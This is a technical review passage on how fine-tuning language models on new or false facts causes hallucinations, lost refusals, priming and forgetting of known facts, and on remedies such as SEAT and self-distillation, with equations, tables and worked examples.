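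Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, found the same loss of refusals in two chat models after training them on fictitious facts or news from 2025. One test question asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama 3 8B was trained before he died, and the original model replied that it did not know. After LoRA training on unrelated fictitious facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

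The original models usually declined to answer questions that nobody could answer. After full fine-tuning, human judges found that none of the replies to such questions admitted not knowing, whichever facts the researchers had used for training. After fine-tuning with LoRA, between 0 and 15% of replies did. Both methods taught the models the new facts almost perfectly, so testing only those facts would not have revealed the problem.

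### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues' relabelling suggests a remedy, but a model trained to answer "I don't know" to a new fact does not learn the fact, which is a drawback when the goal is to add knowledge. Shen and colleagues tested R-tuning, an earlier method for teaching models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, and found that it preserved refusals on at most 19% of unanswerable questions. Mixing examples of unfamiliar questions into the training data preserved refusals on 49 to 81%.

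Their own method, SEAT, needs no examples of refusals. It trains only a random fifth or so of the weights and adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,P_{\text{new}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term teaches the model the new facts. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is a training prompt with the subject replaced by an invented one, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. In the running example, the first term would teach the model that Dawkins wrote *Misery*. The second would preserve the model's original response, including any refusal, to the same question about a made-up title.

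Models trained with SEAT admitted they did not know the answer to 95 to 100% of unanswerable questions, and they still learned almost all the new facts. They also kept answering factual questions they knew, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Llama trained on one of the fictitious sets admitted not knowing on 63% of unanswerable questions with only the second loss term and 81% with only the restriction on weights, so both parts contributed.

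*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each training example by how well the model already knows the fact. The resulting model was about as accurate as one given ordinary fine-tuning, and it expressed uncertainty more often on questions whose answers it did not know. Such methods depend on a good estimate of what the model knows. If the model knows a fact but fails to recall it when tested for that estimate, it may learn to refuse a question it could have answered.

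### Learning the facts before the task

Liu and colleagues address the cause more directly. If training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, then a model that already knows the facts should learn to recall them instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one set of added weights on statements of the facts, each in several wordings.
2. Freeze these weights and train a second set on the actual task, such as writing biographies of the same people.
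3. Remove the first set and keep the second.

In the second step, the model's weights contain John Estes's birth year, so the model can lower its loss by looking the year up. This habit is meant to carry over to facts from pretraining once the first set of weights is removed.

The results support this. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on biographies of invented people and then asked it for biographies of real ones. With the first step, 45.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 15.4% when it was trained on the same invented biographies without that step, and 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. The model also made fewer claims per biography than after ordinary fine-tuning, but it still did better in a comparison that accounted for this. On short factual questions the advantage was much smaller, at 47.9% against 46.4%.

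The researchers also tested whether the second set of weights relied on the first. They stored two conflicting versions of the same invented people in separate sets of fact weights, so that one person was an astrophysicist in one version and an architect in the other. With either set in place, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time, although it had not seen these people while learning the task. With neither set, it gave each version's answer at most 16% of the time.

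The method suits teaching a task rather than new facts, because removing the first set of weights also removes most of the facts. A developer who wants to keep the facts would have to leave those weights in place, and Liu and colleagues' main results do not show how the model would then respond to questions about people it was not trained on.

An extension of the method also taught the model to refuse. The model then said "I don't know" to 85.6% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 85.3% for an existing method. But it also refused 33.6% of the questions it could answer, compared with 35.5% for the existing method. Training a model to refuse can therefore remove many right names along with the wrong ones.

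### How much confidence means

A model can express uncertainty by refusing to answer or through a stated or measured probability. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base models, which have had only their original training, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions were significantly worse calibrated, whether or not the questions used a chat format. Instruction fine-tuning includes much more than facts, so the result does not show how much of the overconfidence comes from rewarding answers the model had no basis for.

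Models carry internal information about whether they recognise a subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that respond to known names such as Sony and the Galapagos Islands, and others that respond to invented ones such as the "Glibberthorn plant". The researchers decided which names counted as known by asking the model about each one's attributes and checking its answers.

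Fine-tuning may disrupt this kind of information. Shen and colleagues found that in the original Llama 3 8B, the final-layer vectors for familiar facts were clearly separate from those for two sets of fictitious facts. After full fine-tuning on one fictitious set, the vectors for the other set, which the model had never seen, became indistinguishable from those for facts it knew. SEAT largely preserved the separation. The loss of separation after full fine-tuning fits the loss of refusals, but Shen and colleagues compared the vectors in a two-dimensional projection, so the distinction may survive in directions the projection leaves out. Zucchet and colleagues found that models were less confident about unseen people, which also suggests that some of the information remains.

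### Why one name and not another

Rewarding answers explains why a model replies with a name, but does little to explain which name it chooses. If every name appears equally often in training, as in Berglund and colleagues' data, a model guessing blindly gives each of 30 names a 1 in 30 probability, whatever the question. A consistent preference for one wrong name must come from something else.

A fine-tuned model can over-use answers it was not trained on. After Pletenev and colleagues taught the model ten new facts, it could no longer correctly answer 409 questions. It gave one of its over-used answers to 29% of them, but an answer from the new facts to only 4%, so most of the over-used answers in these errors did not come from the training. A model that had only learned how common the new answers were would have repeated the new answers instead.

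The behavioural explanation is that fine-tuning rewards a model for giving an answer, whether or not it knows the answer. This explanation is weakest for errors about facts that the model already knew and that were left out of the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to say that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and then says he wrote *Carrie* too. The model already knew that Stephen King wrote *Carrie*, and his name would also have counted as an answer, so a reward for answering does not explain the switch to Dawkins. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the behavioural explanation against interference, in which learning a new fact about one subject disrupts what the model knows about similar subjects. Their results favour interference as the main cause of such errors.

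## How a newly trained answer spreads to questions about other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins" can make its answers about other books wrong. The model may repeat the new answer and credit Dawkins with *Carrie*, or it may lose the right answer, Stephen King, and name a third person. Researchers have studied the first error mainly by training on one strange text at a time. To study the second, they have trained models on thousands of new facts and then tested them on facts they used to get right.

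### Vermilion water

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call the misplaced answers priming. After training, a word becomes more probable in prompts where it does not belong. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true statements through fantastical stories and false encyclopedia entries to shuffled words.

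One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described the colour of polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used vermilion for sand and human skin.

The researchers trained on each text in a separate run. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each training batch, 20 to 40 times in a row, while the model otherwise trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme and computed a priming score for the keyword $w$:

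$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a test prompt such as "The color of the sand typically is", and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over all test prompts. In an invented example, if the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one prompt and from 0.001 to 0.002 after another, the ratios are 100 and 2 and the score is 51. A word can therefore score high and still be improbable, so the researchers also sampled text from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and confirmed that the keywords appeared more often. Priming was much weaker on other themes. A model trained on the vermilion text rarely mentioned vermilion when the prompt was about jobs or countries.

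Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text best predicted priming. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was above. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after training on a text only three times, 20 batches apart. When the text was in the prompt instead, the probability was much more weakly linked to priming.

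A false answer about a famous book is likely to be surprising in this sense. The running example uses a made-up probability of 0.001 for "Richard" after "Misery was written by", which is right at the threshold. But short false statements from CounterFact produced a narrower range of priming than the researchers' own texts, so the Dawkins sentence may cause less priming than a strange story would.

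Sun and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still unknown. One possible explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change in the weights, and that a larger change affects other answers more. They tested this by tracking the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, the texts that the model memorised fastest also primed other answers most, but Gemma and Llama showed no such link.

The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion would first call them bright red-orange, as a stepping stone to "vermilion". For *Misery*, the stepping stone might be "the British biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*", placed just before Dawkins's name. On the 48 texts that had primed most, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama.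 Some of that drop could be chance, since the researchers had picked the most extreme texts. But simply rewording the same texts reduced priming less, so the stepping stones probably had a real effect.

The other remedy is to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. The models still retained the text, but priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. The researchers found this method by accident and cannot explain why it works.

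Models also remember surprising claims longer. In the earlier paper *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-weight PaLM model on five absurd claims, such as that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each claim had a sensible counterpart and a jumbled one with the same keywords. After 200 differently worded presentations, the model still recalled keywords from the absurd claims 10,000 training steps later without seeing the claims again, but it forgot the sensible and jumbled versions much faster. It also began to use "79" for mammals' running speed and DNA content.

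Five claims are a small sample, but the researchers also found that short false facts from CounterFact, repeated 100 times each, persisted through thousands of further training steps. So a developer who trains a model on a false sentence by mistake cannot count on later training to remove it.

### Known facts that disappear

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed that learning new facts, even true ones, can make a model forget old ones. They first sorted questions by whether PaLM 2 could answer them, using ten prompts per question and several sampled answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

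The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones, and most of the loss in accuracy came late in training. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of questions about other, well-known facts at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. In a linear fit, overall accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned facts. On kinds of question absent from the training set, it fell by about 0.3 points. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in longer generated texts and in instruction data.

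Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt this experiment to find the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book, then tested it on held-out known facts of the same kinds. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss.

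Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 11 to 12 points lower than the versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had answered less reliably before. The 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 64% to 43% on facts it had answered correctly under some prompts but not others.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Real facts that a model doesn't know differ in many ways from those it knows, so Kaplan and colleagues next used invented places, each assigned to a real country. They built some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the range of answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned every invented fact with either kind.

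After training on a million invented facts about name-like places, the model scored 39 points lower on held-out known facts. With identifiers, its score never fell by more than 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million. At a million facts, the drop with name-like places was still 38 to 41 points when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels.

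To see whether the loss depends on the degree of resemblance, they replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of an identifier. They measured similarity before fine-tuning, as the average cosine between the model's final-layer vectors for the invented places and for real cities (1 means the same direction). Each version had 10,000 facts:

| Kind of invented place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
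|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built only from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with each step in similarity. The similarities come from the original model, so fine-tuning cannot have created them. Training on identifiers also moved the model's middle-layer vectors for the held-out subjects by a cosine distance of about 5%, which the researchers attribute to learning the question format. Training on name-like places moved them by about 11%.

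### Why similar subjects disturb each other

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model's factual knowledge as one associative memory, a matrix that maps subjects to answers. Let $k_x$ be the model's internal vector for subject $x$, its key, and let $u_y$ be the output direction of answer $y$. The memory is a sum over all stored facts, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$:

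$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The second formula gives the score of answer $y$ when a question is about $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, looking up Milan would return only the direction for Italy. Real keys overlap, so every lookup also returns a little of what is stored for other facts.

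Now the model trains on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$. As in the proof about reversed facts, the gradient for the score of answer $y$ is its current probability $p_y$, minus 1 for the trained answer. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^\top, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The step adds the trained answer and subtracts what the model would have said. For another subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

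$$u_y^\top \Delta W k_h = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The factor $\rho_{jh}$, called the key overlap, is the inner product of the two subjects' keys, which are the model's vectors for those subjects. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" therefore pushes the model's answer about Milan towards Greece in proportion to how similar the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are.

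When a model learns many facts with different answers, the pushes on Milan partly cancel, but the remainder still grows with the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the chance of losing a fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the right answer's lead over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting increases with the learning rate, the number of new facts and their overlap with the old subject. It decreases as the lead grows, which fits the observation that the model forgot more of the facts it had known less reliably.

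### How Bergadena moves Milan

A small example shows how one new fact can overturn an old one. Suppose the memory holds only "Milan is in Italy", and the only possible answers are Italy and Greece, whose output directions are at right angles. All vectors have length 1. Bergadena's key overlaps Milan's by 0.7, close to the similarity in the table above, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

Before training, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena already scores 0.7 for Italy because of the overlap, so the model gives Greece a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.7}) = 0.33$. The first update adds $0.5 \times (1-0.33) = 0.33$ to Bergadena's score for Greece and takes the same amount from Italy. Milan receives 0.7 times each change. Repeating the update gives these scores:

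| Updates | Bergadena: Greece | Bergadena: Italy | Milan: Greece | Milan: Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The model answers correctly about Bergadena after two updates. The third makes it more confident in that answer, but also makes it place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the model would place the new subject in Greece after a single update, but would need about 20,000 updates to place Milan there. By then the probability of Greece for the new subject would be 99.995%, and each further update would have almost no effect.

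The example leaves out almost everything that protects facts in a real model, such as thousands of dimensions, much larger leads for well-known answers, and other training examples that pull in different directions. It also keeps the keys fixed, as the theory does, although the researchers found that real keys move during fine-tuning. The full derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that no held-out fact has one of those answers. Neither assumption held in the experiments, because the same countries came up repeatedly.

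The update formula also suggests why training on a false fact could harm answers about related subjects more than training on a new one, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test this. When the model has not learned an answer, $\bar u$ spreads over many candidates. For *Misery*, it points mostly at Stephen King, so each update pushes the output toward Dawkins and away from King. *Carrie* probably has a key close to that of *Misery*, and for *Carrie* both changes make the right answer less likely. This would fit the finding of Clemente and colleagues that training on contradictions damaged unrelated facts, while training on new facts did not.

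### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare this account of interference with two other explanations. The behavioural explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a habit of answering. The limited-capacity explanation is that the model can store only so much, so new facts replace old ones.

If the habit of guessing were responsible, identifiers should do as much harm as places with ordinary-looking names, because both train the model to answer questions about subjects it has never seen. Identifiers do far less harm, which is good evidence that the habit does not cause most of these losses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because strings that begin with "Loc_" look nothing like ordinary names, and the model could learn to guess only for those strings.

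Gekhman and colleagues found that learning where places are can make a model worse at answering who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers. Such a habit explains the result more easily than interference does. Interference could also spread from one kind of question to another if the subjects' keys overlap, but Kaplan and colleagues could not check this because they ran their invented-place experiments on a single relation.

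If limited capacity caused the losses, they should grow with the number of new facts, whatever the subjects look like. A million identifiers caused almost no loss, but the model may have been far from full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts come to about 8 million bits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that small models trained almost to saturation could not take in new information without overwriting old knowledge. Capacity is therefore an unlikely cause of the losses in the Qwen experiment, but it may matter for small models trained on very large amounts of text.

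Interference fits the graded results best. Its formula is only a rough guide, however. A similarity of 0.45, which is what the identifiers had, is not small. In the example above, an overlap of 0.45 would move Milan after seven updates. If one uses the measured similarities as overlaps, a million identifiers also add up to a much larger $S_h$ than 10,000 name-like places:

$$10^6 \times 0.45^2 \approx 202{,}000 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 10^4 \times 0.71^2 \approx 5{,}000$$

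By the formula, the identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting than the name-like places, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Here even the ranking is wrong, so final-layer similarity cannot be the overlap that causes the forgetting.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

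One possible reason for the mismatch is that part of the similarity is common to all subjects. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the two parts in a small model whose keys have the form

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All keys share the direction $\mu$, while $e_i$ is random and specific to one fact. Training on each new fact produces an update partly along $\mu$, and that part affects every old fact equally. If the new answers are spread evenly over all the possibilities, these shared parts mostly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues had balanced the countries in their invented facts, so the shared part of the similarity may have done little damage there. Most of the damage would then have come from the specific resemblance between names.

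The weight updates that training examples share add up when the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on two groups of invented people with separate sets of possible answers, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the first group during fine-tuning, so the facts it recovered must have survived in the weights.

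The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the part of the vector that identifies one fact. This helps early in fine-tuning, when the individual parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift weakens the correct answers, so training reverses it. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared part from the output scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

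They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, and tested its recall of CounterFact facts it had known before. When the new facts assigned random employers and cities to invented people, recall of the old facts again fell, recovered and then slowly declined. Recall kept falling when the new facts were instead about which company makes a real product. The kind of product helps predict its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

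A model that answers "Dawkins" for *Carrie* may still have the link to King. The effect is less certain outside the synthetic setting, because the experiment covered only one pretrained model and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar early collapse in their small models. Within a few hundred steps, the models' recall of the original people fell sharply, though they had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final loss but not the initial drop.

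The shared direction could also cause priming, though nobody has tested this. A text about joy and vermilion trains the model on only one answer, so nothing cancels the push towards "vermilion". Prompts about colours have more in common with that text than prompts about jobs do, which would explain why priming mostly stays within a theme. A sentence that names only Dawkins also trains the model on a single answer.

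### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the loss with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. Then they continued on the full data with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}}\big)$$

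The second term, with strength $\lambda$, works like the one in SEAT but compares the two models on the training texts. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% without it.

The teacher does not know the new facts, so the penalty might seem to block them. But with $\lambda = 1$, and leaving aside a temperature setting the researchers also used, the total loss for one answer is lowest when the model averages the trained answer and the teacher's prediction:

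$$P_{\text{model}}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{1}[y=a] + P_{\text{teacher}}(y)\big)$$

The trained answer $a$ gets at least half the probability, which makes it the most likely answer, and each of the other candidates keeps half the probability the teacher gave it. In the associative memory, interference is a change in answer scores. Old and new subjects have similar keys, so limiting these changes for a new subject, Bergadena, also limits them for an old one, Milan.

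Penalties on weight changes worked much less well. The best of them left held-out accuracy at 83%, against 91% for self-distillation. The size of a weight change is the same whether or not the new key overlaps Milan's, so such a penalty cannot single out the harmful changes. The model has to preserve the teacher's ranking of plausible answers. In another test, with 10,000 name-like places, held-out accuracy fell by about 3 points when the distillation penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. With 76 random tokens, it fell by about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

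The method does not need a saved set of old facts. Marek and colleagues applied a similar penalty to text the model generated itself and nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models close to capacity.

A developer who wants to teach a format or style, and no facts, can instead freeze part of the model. Kaplan and colleagues compared which weights to train:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Trained known facts | Held-out known facts |
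|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Half-measure: MLP output matrices only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All MLP weights | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention weights is enough for the model to learn how to answer a question, but the MLPs store much of its factual knowledge. Attention also has far fewer weights than the MLPs in this model, which may be part of the reason training it alone taught the model so little. Across the table, held-out accuracy falls as the share of new facts learned rises, so freezing seems to protect old facts only by preventing the model from learning new ones. The paper is inconsistent about how far this extends. According to its discussion of the larger models, training all the attention weights together still causes forgetting, and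 only training a single attention matrix avoids it.

Both methods also reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts when the training data was ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to the reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard training and 47.2% for attention-only training. The test used only 229 facts and 200 instructions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

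None of these experiments applied self-distillation to a false fact. For an unknown fact, the teacher spreads its probability over many guesses, so the new answer easily becomes the most probable. But for *Misery*, the teacher might give King 0.9 and Dawkins almost nothing. The averaging formula then gives Dawkins 0.50 and King 0.45. The model would answer "Dawkins", but the margin is so small that it might answer "King" if the question were reworded.

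## When the answer for a new subject is a guess from what the model already knows

Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that, in a certain novel, the emblem of Paris is a crab, the emblem of Rome is a crab and the emblem of Tokyo is a zebra. If someone then asks for the emblem of Munich, the model may well answer "crab", even though the training text never mentioned Munich or linked the animals to continents. The model already knew that Munich is in Europe, like Paris and Rome, and guessed that it had the same emblem.

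Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalisation. If a text says that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, her native language is probably, but not necessarily, French. A two-hop answer must be true if the two facts it combines are true.

### Crabs for Europe, zebras for Asia

Mehri and Schütze built 70 tests of this kind from relations that models already know, such as the continent of a place or the city of a company's headquarters. For each relation, they replaced each distinct answer with an animal drawn at random from a list of 179. If $e(u)$ is the original answer for subject $u$ and $\pi$ is the random assignment, the new answer is $\pi(e(u))$. For example, if $\pi(\text{Europe}) = \text{crab}$, the new answer for every European place is "crab".

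They fine-tuned eleven open models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, on some of the subjects and tested them on the others. The training data covered at least four subjects for each answer but never included the original relation or the rule. Each fact appeared 80 times in training, in four wordings, and the test used a fifth wording. After training, every model had perfect accuracy on the trained subjects, so a wrong answer about Munich cannot be due to too little training.

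The study compares three measures:

| Measure | Model | Subjects | Test in the continent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Original | Trained | Is "Europe" the most probable continent after "Paris is located in"? |
| Linear readability | Original | Trained | Can a linear probe find "Europe" in the model's vector for Paris? |
| Generalisation | Fine-tuned | Held out | Is "crab" the most probable of the animals for Munich? |

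The probe works on the vector at the last token of the subject's name. It first reduces this vector to 16 numbers, $z$, which describe the directions in which the subjects differ most. It then gives each continent a score, a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(e \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_e^\top z + b_e)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(w_{e'}^\top z + b_{e'})}$$

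If Paris scored 2 for Europe, 0.5 for Asia and −1 for Africa, and there were no other continents, the probe would give Europe a probability of 0.79. Mehri and Schütze learned the weights $w_e$ from some subjects and tested the probe on others, so memorising individual subjects would not help it. Their score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A high score therefore means the vectors for European places have something in common that a weighted sum can pick out.

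### Why recall predicts less

Within each model, the researchers calculated how closely the measures go together across the 70 relations, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Correlation with generalisation | Range over the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
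| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of answers, the number of trained subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. The choice of animals made little difference. On the smallest model, labels from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

Recall predicts generalisation mostly because relations that a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable. A model could in principle store the continent of every place as a separate entry and score perfectly on recall, yet its vectors for Paris and Munich might have nothing in common that training could link to "crab". Mehri and Schütze call facts stored this way inert, and facts that support new learning active.

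The formula for interference between similar subjects suggests how the shared part helps, though the study does not derive this. Suppose the model starts out giving "crab" and "zebra" the same probability. To a first approximation, one round of training on all the places changes Munich's score for "crab", relative to "zebra", by

$$\eta\left(\sum_{j \in \text{Europe}} \rho_{j,\text{Munich}} - \sum_{j \in \text{Asia}} \rho_{j,\text{Munich}}\right)$$

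where $\rho$ is the key overlap and $\eta$ the learning rate. If Munich overlaps four European places by 0.6 each and four Asian ones by 0.5 each, the difference is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, in favour of "crab". The overlap that makes a model place Milan in Greece can thus also give Munich the right animal. Whether the answer is right depends on whether subjects with similar vectors also share the new answer.

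### When Munich gets the zebra

The fine-tuned models gave 37,571 wrong answers about held-out subjects. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong animal back into the answer it stood for, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". They then checked whether that answer was among the probe's top three for the subject, or among the original model's top three when asked for the continent. When several explanations fitted an error, each got an equal share of the credit.

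The wrong answer was among the probe's top three answers for 21.5% of the errors, and among the original model's top three for 11.5%. Some matches are coincidences, so the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, which keeps any general preference for certain animals but breaks the link to the subject. The shares fell to 8.8% and 7.3%. Always giving the most common trained answer matched only 5.0% of the errors, so a guess that ignores the subject explains few of them.

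The probe therefore helps explain individual mistakes, but it accounts for just over a fifth of them, and the rest have other explanations or none. It is much better at predicting which relations will generalise than at predicting what wrong answer a model will give about a particular subject, such as Munich.

The training sentences are all set in a novel and contradict nothing the model knows, so applying the results to false claims about the world is an inference. Crediting several of Stephen King's novels to Richard Dawkins would replace one author with another throughout a group, much as "crab" replaces "Europe". The model might then guess that Dawkins also wrote *Carrie*. But "King" would compete with the new answer for every title, whereas no place had an emblem before training. A single sentence about *Misery* would also give the model much less to generalize from than four subjects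 per answer.

Presenting the facts as fiction may affect what a model learns. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on documents labelled as false can still make a model believe them, but that instructing the model during training to pretend they are true largely prevents this.

### Giving a model better vectors

The correlations don't show that the original vectors cause good generalisation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether they do by changing the vectors. They trained 278 small transformers on text that described distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities but didn't give the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines that join cities. Each training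 question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test questions mixed the two groups.

The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the internal vectors raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Adding the wrong cities' coordinates left it at 17%, so the gain depended on using the correct coordinates.

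Yang and Park also trained two poor models to match the layer-5 vectors of a good one, which raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. The method also worked in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on two-hop questions about invented people. Accuracy was 22% after ordinary fine-tuning, 26% when the researchers held the model's own vectors in place, and 40% when they copied vectors from a better version of the model.

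These results are good evidence that the vectors a model starts with affect how it generalises, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence that linear readability in particular matters. In the city experiment, the top tenth of models on a linear probe included only seven of the 15 that generalised well, and no other single measure reliably identified the models that generalised well.

Subjects can acquire similar vectors by sharing properties in the training text. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities in nested groups and mixed sentences about their shared properties into the continued pretraining of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. They also taught the models one extra property of a single entity. For that entity's closest relative, the models gave the extra property a higher probability than properties taught only for members of other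 groups. This difference disappeared when the shared properties were removed.

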